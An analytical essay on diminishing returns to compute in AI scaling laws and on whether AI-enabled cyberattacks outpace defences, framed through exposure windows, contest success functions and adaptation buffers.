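In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks why AI companies treat such laws as good news. He starts with two charts from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American secondary-school students, one against the compute used to train the model and the other against the compute it used to answer. The points lie close to rising straight lines, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the compute needed to solve it grows exponentially, as it does when trying every possible solution in turn.

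Ord finds the same pattern in the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

The charts of the 2020 scaling law show steep, straight lines, but the steepness is meaningless because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is slower than exponential growth. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice rarely exceed three. The Chinchilla curve looks worse to Ord because it bends away from even this power law.

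Ord doesn't conclude that the companies made a mistake. When they discovered the scaling laws, the largest training runs were cheap enough for a rich company to multiply their cost by thousands, and a system that could do much of the world's work would repay the expense. On his account, AI has improved impressively per year but poorly per unit of compute. The laws are evidence that scaling is predictable, which investors value, but not that it is efficient.

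His comparison with intractable problems is loose. In computer science, exponential growth refers to how the work increases with the size of a problem, such as the number of cities that a salesman must visit. A model's exam score doesn't measure problem size in this sense. To get from 60 to 70 per cent, the model must solve additional questions, which may be far harder than the ones it already solves.

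Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, describes what better progress would look like on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. A method that needs a third as much compute for every result moves the whole curve to the left without changing its slope. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, is a bigger improvement. For example, alpha–beta pruning lets chess programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. In the best case, this halves the exponent in the amount of compute the search needs, which doubles the slope. When METR gave people and AI models the same machine-learning research tasks, the people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than the models' did.

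A straight line alone doesn't show that a reasoning model is doing anything clever. Ord points out that researchers got almost equally straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent by running older models many times on each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. He guessed that o1 did better than this, but nobody outside OpenAI could check because the company had left the numbers off its compute axes.

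The charts for o3, o1's successor, had numbers on their axes, but the two models' compute ranges did not overlap. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the cheaper version of o3 used over ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1, and the expensive version used over 1,000 times as much. The expensive version scored 88 per cent and cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. OpenAI had also trained o3 on puzzles of this kind. Ord estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years. He concluded that the chart showed years of progress rather than three months.

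His reading of the chart was sound, but progress was far faster than he forecast. A year after o3's result, Genbeta's *Hace un año, ChatGPT logró algo* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent at about a 390th of the cost. The curve had moved left much faster than the historical average, and a large enough shift in one year matters to users even if the slope stays the same.

### Logarithmic returns outside AI

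Logarithmic returns are common outside computing. In *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a general explanation for fields made up of many disparate problems, such as medical research.

Suppose that a field has 100 problems that take between 1 and 10 hours to solve, 100 that take between 10 and 100 hours, 100 that take between 100 and 1,000, and so on. A team that spends up to 10 hours on each problem solves 100 of them. With 100 hours for each it solves 200, and with 1,000 hours it solves 300. In general, if the number of problems with difficulty near *d* is proportional to 1/*d*, then the number solved with effort *x* is

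$$N(x) = \int_{d_0}^{x} \frac{m}{u}\,du = m \ln \frac{x}{d_0}$$

where *d*₀ is the difficulty of the easiest problem and *m* is a constant. Each doubling of effort solves the same number of further problems.

Problems are likely to be spread out this way if their difficulty is the product of many separate factors. A drug may need a target, a molecule, a way to reach the right tissue and a successful trial, and each of these can multiply the difficulty of the whole project. Products of many independent factors tend to form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A wide bell curve is nearly flat around its peak, so returns are close to logarithmic over a large range. Outside that range, in either direction, each doubling of compute solves fewer problems.

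The same reasoning explains the S-curve of exam accuracy. Each question has a threshold level of compute above which models start to answer it correctly. Accuracy at a given level of compute is the share of questions whose thresholds lie below it, and a wide spread of thresholds makes the middle of the curve long and straight. On this view, the straight lines in OpenAI's charts reflect the variety of the questions at least as much as the method that answered them. This weakens Ord's suggestion that exponentially rising costs indicate brute force, because an excellent method would also produce a straight line on a mixed set of questions.

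The logarithmic law applies to a collection of problems, not to a single problem, which a team either solves or doesn't. It can fail when many problems have nearly the same difficulty, because a small increase in effort can then solve most of them at once. It also describes the number of problems solved rather than their value, and the 300th solution may be worth more than the first 299 together.

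### Three replies to Ord

One reply is that the unit of progress is arbitrary. Ord's 20th power comes from defining accuracy as 1/*L*. If accuracy is instead defined as 1/(*L* − *E*), with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the compute required grows only as about the 6.5th power of accuracy. Neither definition is a better measure of intelligence, and converting index points to time horizons makes the same progress exponential. The same objection applies to the units optimists prefer. Whatever the unit of progress, each of the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, but calling the steps equally large requires an interval scale.

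Another reply is that compute is only one input. Better algorithms also increase effective compute every year, though estimates of how much vary widely. Ord uses a factor of 3 a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates a factor between 16 and 60 by tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability score. This estimate covers more than better pretraining, because capability scores include gains made after pretraining and newer models can learn from the outputs of stronger ones.

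Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure from a controlled experiment. They trained small models using different combinations of published methods and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what the largest runs use, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models.

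Ord accepts that algorithms improve, but says that the improvements only change the constant in front of the scaling law. However, some innovations have a benefit that grows with the size of the training run, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one of his hypothetical examples, a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If that saving grew as a fixed power of compute, it would raise the exponent of the 2020 law from 0.050 to about 0.056. Halving the loss would then take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million. The returns themselves would improve, but they would still be poor by Ord's standard.

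The most practically important reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model useful for something new. Lower error rates also let a model finish longer tasks, because one mistake can ruin a long piece of work. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, measured on some of OpenAI's own code that is kept out of training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A later model, at about 0.76, only 16 per cent lower than GPT-4, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

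These figures show that large changes in ability accompanied small changes in loss, but not how much the loss contributed. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that many aspects of the models were improving at the same time. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss, either. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Ord had allowed that practical and financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures, so he could accept all of this without giving up his claim about compute.

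### The fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's figures are also a reason to ask whether returns to compute have improved. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the company's record for METR. In their fit, pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

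A power law with steady growth in compute would have produced a slowdown. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = p\,(L - E)\,\ln g$$

which declines as *L* approaches the floor. For the fall to become seven times as fast with the same exponent and floor, ln *g* must have become at least seven times as large. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would have had to become 17-fold. Growth of tenfold a year, the usual estimate for the industry's effective compute, would have had to become ten-million-fold, which is not credible. So either OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing slowly before 2026, or the returns changed.

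There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining compute grew slowly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. A training run large enough to stay on the old trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company had found ways to improve its models with less compute. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from early 2023. The "seven times" figure therefore compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI hardly scaled up pretraining.

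gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, builds a full explanation on this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the base model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the accumulated research, and then used the large stock of chips that it had acquired in the meantime. Pachocki's account is similar. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If they are right, part of the fast decline is a backlog, which OpenAI can clear only once.

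METR's lines plot loss against time, so they combine *returns to compute* (the gains from running the same method with more operations) and *returns to research* (the gains from better methods and data with the same number of operations). Either can steepen the lines. To separate them, we would need the loss of models trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, both before and after February 2026. Without such data, the record is compatible with the old exponent and is not evidence that returns to compute have stopped diminishing.

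Anthropic's figures suggest that research can achieve a great deal without record amounts of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, and many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a year earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Such advances would raise the returns to research and could make the loss fall very fast, even if a tenfold increase in compute still reduced it by as little as it did in 2020.

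The measurements may distort the shape of the curve. Ord raised this concern about OpenAI's chart because the way OpenAI divides text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token looks worse than it would have with the old tokens. That could hide some progress before 2025, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. Microsoft has suggested measuring the loss per byte of text, which would avoid the problem.

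The unknown floor is a harder problem. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 8 per cent of the reducible loss if the floor is 0, 23 per cent if it is 0.50 and 60 per cent if it is 0.66. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor while smaller reductions in loss bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a slower fall in loss would not show that capability growth had slowed, and the recent acceleration doesn't show how much capability growth sped up.

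### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*. In this stage, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to attempts that a grader scored highly. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and IT之家 lists the results.

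| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models compared but scored below both reasoning models. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, at nearly constant loss. Plotting capability against pretraining compute alone would therefore give a misleading estimate of the returns.

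Reinforcement learning has its own diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord went back to the two o1 charts and compared their slopes. If *T* is the compute for reinforcement learning and *I* the compute for inference, the straight lines correspond to

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b_T \log_{10} T + b_I \log_{10} I$$

Ord found that *b*ᵀ was about half of *b*ᴵ. A tenfold increase in inference therefore raised accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning did, and matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much training. This estimate comes from one model on one exam, and later training methods may have a different slope. A developer also pays for training only once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

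The poor slope mattered little at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training compute. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the total, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubles the total, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Companies could make large gains for a while with relatively little extra compute, and those gains would look like a lasting change in the returns to training compute.

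nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts begun that year, sees this pattern in the capabilities index. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The post suggests that each company sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that Anthropic simply did so later. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's work on AI research. The timing alone cannot decide between them, but the forecasts differ. AI research assistants can keep getting better, while a company can move from little reinforcement learning to a lot only once.

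Some companies may already have passed the point where they can greatly increase reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute alone makes the whole training run about 5.5 times as large.

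## What the outpacing argument needs from a measure

If returns to compute are logarithmic, people who worry about misuse might take comfort, since slower growth in AI capability would seem to leave more time for defence. Whether it does depends on the outpacing argument, which in full has four premises:

1. The capability of AI-enabled attacks grows exponentially.
2. Defences against those attacks grow more slowly.
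3. Attack and defence share a unit of measurement.
4. Harm depends on the gap between them.

The conclusion is that harm will grow. People who make the argument rarely state the third and fourth premises, but the conclusion fails without them. Suppose that attack capability starts at *A*₀ and multiplies by *a* each year, while defence starts at *D*₀ and multiplies by a smaller factor *d*. After *t* years,

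$$\frac{A}{D} = \frac{A_0}{D_0}\left(\frac{a}{d}\right)^t$$

The ratio of attack to defence grows without limit, and eventually so does the difference. The date at which attack overtakes defence depends on where the two sides start. If attack grows eightfold a year and defence twofold, a defence that starts 1,000 times as strong as the attack loses its lead in five years, and one that starts twice as strong loses it in six months.

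*Anthropic Mythos*, by the entrepreneur Steve Blank, comes closest to stating the whole argument. Blank writes about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in 2026, and assumes that the attackers' advantage doubles every four months. With three doublings a year, a response that is adequate today would be "eight times too slow" in a year and 64 times too slow in two. Blank concludes that defenders must raise their investment as fast as the offence grows, although he hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually restore a balance. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, similarly argues that defenders have caught up with each new kind of attack for three decades only because the gap stayed small enough to close.

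Other warnings are less precise. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, March 2026) reported that three prominent security experts believed AI was discovering flaws "exponentially faster than defenders can respond". One of them, Kevin Mandia, expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

In June, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." That sentence contains no growth rate, and CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* pointed out that the agencies cited no secret evidence for it. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged organisations to use "the defenders' window" to secure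 their systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). These are claims about time, and they could be true even if nothing about AI grows exponentially.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The argument equivocates if its first premise is true of one measure and its second of another. Alex Stamos, another of Otto's experts, said that "exploit discovery has gone exponential", but added that AI could not yet turn most discoveries into working attack code that gets past modern processors' protections. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* found that Mythos and similar models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. So the first premise may hold for the number of flaws found, and the second for the number repaired.

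Both numbers count flaws, but they don't compare attack with defence, because defenders find flaws too. Stamos's example was AI companies that had found thousands of bugs and lacked the staff to check or fix them. Suppose such companies find 100 flaws a month, this rate doubles every four months, and they fix 100 a month throughout. After a year they are finding 800 a month and the backlog is growing by 700 a month. If attackers know none of these flaws, the backlog has so far harmed nobody, but if they run the same model and find the same flaws, they can use any that remain unfixed to break in. The rates of finding and fixing flaws are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the harm.

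A similar problem affects headline growth rates. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities "are doubling every four months". Only a quantity measured on a ratio scale can double, so the figure must refer to a particular quantity, and comparing attack with defence requires using the same quantity for both. The four-month figure can't be compared directly with the time a hospital takes to install an update, because it describes a growth rate rather than a delay.

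### Ratio or difference

Even with a shared unit, the "gap" in the fourth premise could be a ratio or a difference. Suppose that attack capability doubles every four months and that defence follows the same curve 12 months behind. Twelve months contain three doublings, so

$$D(t) = A(t-12) = \frac{A(t)}{2^{3}} = \frac{A(t)}{8}$$

The table shows this case on two scales. The index on the right gains 10 points whenever the exponential measure grows eightfold.

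| Year | Attack / defence (exponential) | Ratio | Difference | Attack / defence (index) | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 1 | 8 | 7 | 20 / 10 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 / 8 | 8 | 56 | 30 / 20 | 1.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 512 / 64 | 8 | 448 | 40 / 30 | 1.33 | 10 |
| 4 | 4,096 / 512 | 8 | 3,584 | 50 / 40 | 1.25 | 10 |

On the exponential measure, attack stays eight times as high as defence while the difference grows. On the linear index, the difference stays at 10 points while the ratio falls towards 1. One can therefore describe the same events as a growing, constant or shrinking gap. In every row, defenders can match what attackers could do a year earlier.

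Economists have studied the same choice in *contest success functions*, formulas that turn two sides' efforts into a probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. With efforts *C*₁ and *C*₂, side 1 wins with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

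The left-hand formula depends on the ratio of the efforts and the right-hand one on their difference. The constants *m* and *k* set how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result.

With the exponential numbers as efforts and *m* set to 1, the ratio formula gives attackers an 89 per cent chance of success every year. The difference formula gives the same result when applied to the index with *k* at about 0.21. If the formulas are swapped, the attackers' chances fall from 67 per cent towards 50 under the ratio formula and rise towards certainty under the difference formula. Forecasting their chances therefore requires knowing both how fast capability grows and how it affects success.

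Hirshleifer used "effort" to mean countable resources such as troops, so evidence could favour one formula over the other. He expected the ratio of the two sides' efforts to matter on a uniform battlefield where both are fully informed. He thought the difference would matter where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires, since a side that commits no resources still keeps something under those conditions.

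For AI misuse, whether to compare attackers and defenders by ratio or by difference depends on the harm. The ratio suits a race for a single prize, such as finding a particular flaw first. If both sides search at random and attackers search eight times as fast, attackers win eight races in nine, however fast both sides become. The difference suits harm from whatever gets past a defence of limited capacity. If criminals send 8 million fraudulent messages and filters can stop 1 million, 7 million arrive. If those numbers grow to 64 million and 8 million, the ratio is unchanged but 56 million arrive.

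Other harms depend on neither. An engineered virus could cause a pandemic if one group made and released it before vaccines and disease monitoring were ready. Once the group can do this, doubling its capability again would add little to the danger.

### When both sides grow together

The balance can shift even when the ratio and the difference both stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the ease of attack when both sides invest more. An older definition treated the balance as a fixed number, such as $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence. They replace it with a quantity that can change with the level of investment. If *F*(*A*, *D*) is the success that an attacker can expect from investment *A* against defensive investment *D*, the ratio needed for a chosen level of success *S*\* is

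$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}$$

The larger this number, the less an attacker has to spend relative to the defender.

Their main example concerns *zero-days*, which in their model are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains *N* flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

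$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker expects to have 9 zero-days, since the defender is unlikely to have found many of the same ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker expects 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Both sides find the same number of flaws in every case, so the ratio is always 1 and the difference always 0, but the danger rises and then falls.

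Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps along a border and large ones can cover all of it. They identify a set of conditions that is sufficient to produce the pattern. Attackers must be able to exploit gaps in the defence when investment is low, and defenders must be able to cover every point of attack when it is high. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there, and an attacker stopped at every point must fail overall.

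Missile defence probably fails the condition of full coverage, because too many interceptors would get in one another's way. In a simple model, each interceptor hits the missile it is aimed at with probability *P*, and each missile that gets through hits the defended target with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

$$E[S] = Q A (1-P)^{D/A}$$

Doubling both *A* and *D* leaves the exponent unchanged and doubles the hits.

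Adding a delay to the model of software flaws shows that faster exponential growth raises the peak number of zero-days but doesn't change how long defenders take to catch up. Say defenders are 12 months behind, and the number of flaws each side has found doubles every four months. When attackers have found all 100 flaws, defenders have found 12 or 13, which leaves about 88 zero-days. If the numbers instead double once a year, defenders have found 50 by then, which leaves 50 zero-days. In both cases, defenders find the last flaw 12 months after attackers do.

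The model has important limits, several of which Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. It covers a single round of conflict with no new flaws, but programmers write new code every day. Defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Better AI models might also find subtler flaws that no earlier model could, which would raise *N*. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, guesses that Mythos and earlier methods found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, and that no later model will therefore find as many old flaws there as Mythos did. If he is right, defenders could feasibly find all *N* flaws in that code.

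Chauvin also questions the assumption that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both examine the same code with the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion when they relax that assumption.

A more serious problem is that their model counts a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, someone must fix the software and every user must install the fix. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who delay installing it are in more danger than before. Chauvin therefore expects defence to win in the long run but 2026 and 2027 to be rough. He is more pessimistic about AI agents that break into live networks, which he expects to favour attackers for a long time.

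Others doubt that technology upsets the balance for long. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares the fear that it will be badly upset with past predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. High oil prices gave people reasons to find more oil and use less of it, as frequent attacks give them reasons to invest in defence. But the comparison doesn't show how long the adjustment takes or how much damage occurs in the meantime.

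The historical evidence for stability is also weak. A popular argument relies on a chart of deaths in conflict over the centuries, which shows no long-run trend. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) grants that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but objects that the chart's logarithmic scale obscures large changes and that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance.

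### The exposure window

One can restate the outpacing argument without any scale of capability. For a particular attack on a particular target, let *T*ᴬ be the date on which the attack becomes affordable to someone willing to carry it out. Let *T*ᴰ be the date on which the target has a working defence. The *exposure window* is the time between them:

$$W = \max(0,\; T_D - T_A)$$

If the defence is ready first, there is no exposure window. Otherwise, the expected harm is the length of the window in months multiplied by the number of attempts per month, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The outpacing argument is then that exposure windows are opening or getting longer.

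This version survives any rescaling that preserves order. Suppose that an attack becomes affordable when a capability score *c* reaches a threshold *θ*, and let *f* be any function that gives larger outputs for larger inputs. Then

$$c(t) \ge \theta \iff f(c(t)) \ge f(\theta)$$

An ordinal scale is enough for the outpacing argument. Applying *f* can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it also moves the threshold, so the curve crosses it on the same date. In the earlier table, attackers reach 64 on the exponential measure when they reach 30 on the index, and defenders reach both levels a year later.

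Linear progress can outpace a slow defence. Suppose attackers start at 10 index points and gain 10 a year, and disabling a hospital's equipment takes 30. The attack becomes possible after two years. If hospitals start replacing the equipment after one year and need five years to finish, they are exposed for four years.

Exponential progress need not outpace a defence that uses the same models. Suppose that capability doubles every four months, that defenders get each new model six months before attackers, and that defenders need three months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. They would finish the repairs three months before attackers get the model. The same would be true if capability doubled every month, provided that defenders kept their six-month lead and could still finish the repairs in three months.

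Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, is a current example. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used methods, though they did not consider these weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended, according to DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. Officials in the United States and Britain have set a goal of switching by the start of 2031, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported. If a practical attack on the old methods became affordable at the start of 2029, the two companies would have no exposure window, while an organisation that only just met the official goal would have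 a two-year window.

Stored data complicates the example. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Switching encryption methods in 2027 cannot protect messages an adversary copied in 2026. For a secret that must last until 2040, the relevant defence date is the day its owner first sends it, because any practical attack before 2040 exposes whatever was sent under the old methods.

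### When growth rates still matter

A single exposure window depends on two dates, but the growth rate helps to set how soon the next threat follows. Suppose that each new kind of attack becomes possible when capability passes a certain threshold. If capability multiplies by *g* each year, the time between thresholds *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is

$$\frac{\ln(\theta_2/\theta_1)}{\ln g}$$

The interval also depends on how far apart the thresholds lie, as the table shows for a capability that doubles every four months.

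| Thresholds | Months between successive threats |
|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4.0, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 |
| 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | 4, 8, 16, 32 |

So the same exponential growth can bring new threats at an increasing, steady or decreasing rate. We would expect a steady rate if the difficulty of attacks is distributed as Cotton-Barratt proposed for research problems, with as many between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on. Nobody has a list of the real thresholds, so anyone who forecasts a flood of new threats from exponential growth alone is making an assumption about how the thresholds are spaced.

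The interval matters because windows can overlap. On average, the number of windows open at once is the length of a window divided by the interval between threats. If each window lasts 12 months and a new threat arrives every four months, defenders face three at a time. If one arrives every month, they face 12. The same experts, officials and budgets may have to deal with all of them, so each defence could take longer, which would lengthen each window.

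Faster progress can also shorten the defenders' lead. Suppose the models available to attackers trail the best ones by seven points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, attackers need six months to make up the difference, but at twice that rate they need only three. Acceleration hurts defenders in this way only if the lead stays constant in points rather than in months, which is an empirical question.

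### Adaptation and the time available for it

Much of the policy literature already treats defence as a matter of timing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. It contrasts adaptation with controlling which capabilities companies develop and who gets them. Such control becomes harder each year as training a model to a given level gets cheaper.

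They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate each with the example of criminals using AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by hiding the staff's contact details. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and using software that flags suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company might keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen files.

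These measures affect different parts of the expected harm. Restricting access to a model delays when an attack becomes affordable. A good defence closes the window, and a remedy reduces the damage from each successful attack while the window is open. Backup power in hospitals, for instance, keeps patients alive during an attack on the electricity grid. The length of a window is a poor guide to risk by itself, because a year of exposure to a minor fraud can matter less than a week of exposure to a pandemic.

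To adapt, a society must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it can do this well. The response time, from the first step to a working defence, can be very long. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage would be permanent even if institutions caught up soon afterwards. Their framework organises possible responses, but it doesn't show that societies could carry them out in time.

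In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner defines an *adaptation buffer* as the period between when people can foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and when that ability becomes widespread. Responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely, she argues that such a policy would have to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year, rather than the frontier, which gets more expensive. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until governments have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

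If the response starts when the buffer does, takes *r* months, and the buffer lasts *B* months, the exposure window is

$$W = \max(0,\; r - B)$$

Toner suggests lengthening *B* from both ends. Limited restrictions can delay the spread of a capability, and better testing can reveal it earlier. Her example of such testing is trials that measure how much AI models help novices make biological weapons.

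The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured part of the buffer for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a defence takes nine months from the release of a closed model, the old gap would leave a window for attackers of up to three months, and the new gap would leave one of two to five months.

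AISI reached these figures by asking which earlier closed model each open-weight model resembled, so it needed only the order of the models and their release dates. The figures are still uncertain. GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, but AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few networks. AISI also warns that the figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber capability that closed models made in April 2026.

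The buffer may also be shorter than the gap between models. Bernardi and colleagues point out that attackers can jailbreak closed models or steal them. Toner adds that a new technique might make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't expect adaptation to be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

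Defenders also finish at different times. Anthropic gave large technology companies early access to Mythos, but Blank doubts that this will help county water utilities, regional hospitals or school districts, whose systems he expects to stay unpatched for years. The release date of a better defensive tool therefore doesn't show when they will be protected. A six-month buffer might give a large bank enough time to patch but make almost no difference to a small hospital that runs the same software.

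### Conditions on a suitable measure

A measure can test the outpacing argument only if it helps show whether attacks succeed. A count of flaws found doesn't show this if nobody knows who found them or whether the targets have repaired them. Scores in simulated attacks are more informative, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes an attack there might still fail against a well-defended company. A general capability score is less informative than a simulated attack score, because a rise in it could come entirely from better performance in mathematics.

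The measure must also cover both attackers and defenders. Both look for software flaws, so we can compare how many each side finds in the same code. Only attackers try to evade security systems, so their success at evasion must be compared with defenders' success at detecting intruders. If AI improves at evasion, attackers gain an advantage only to the extent that detection doesn't keep up. The comparison must also include work that only defenders do, such as installing a patch on every machine.

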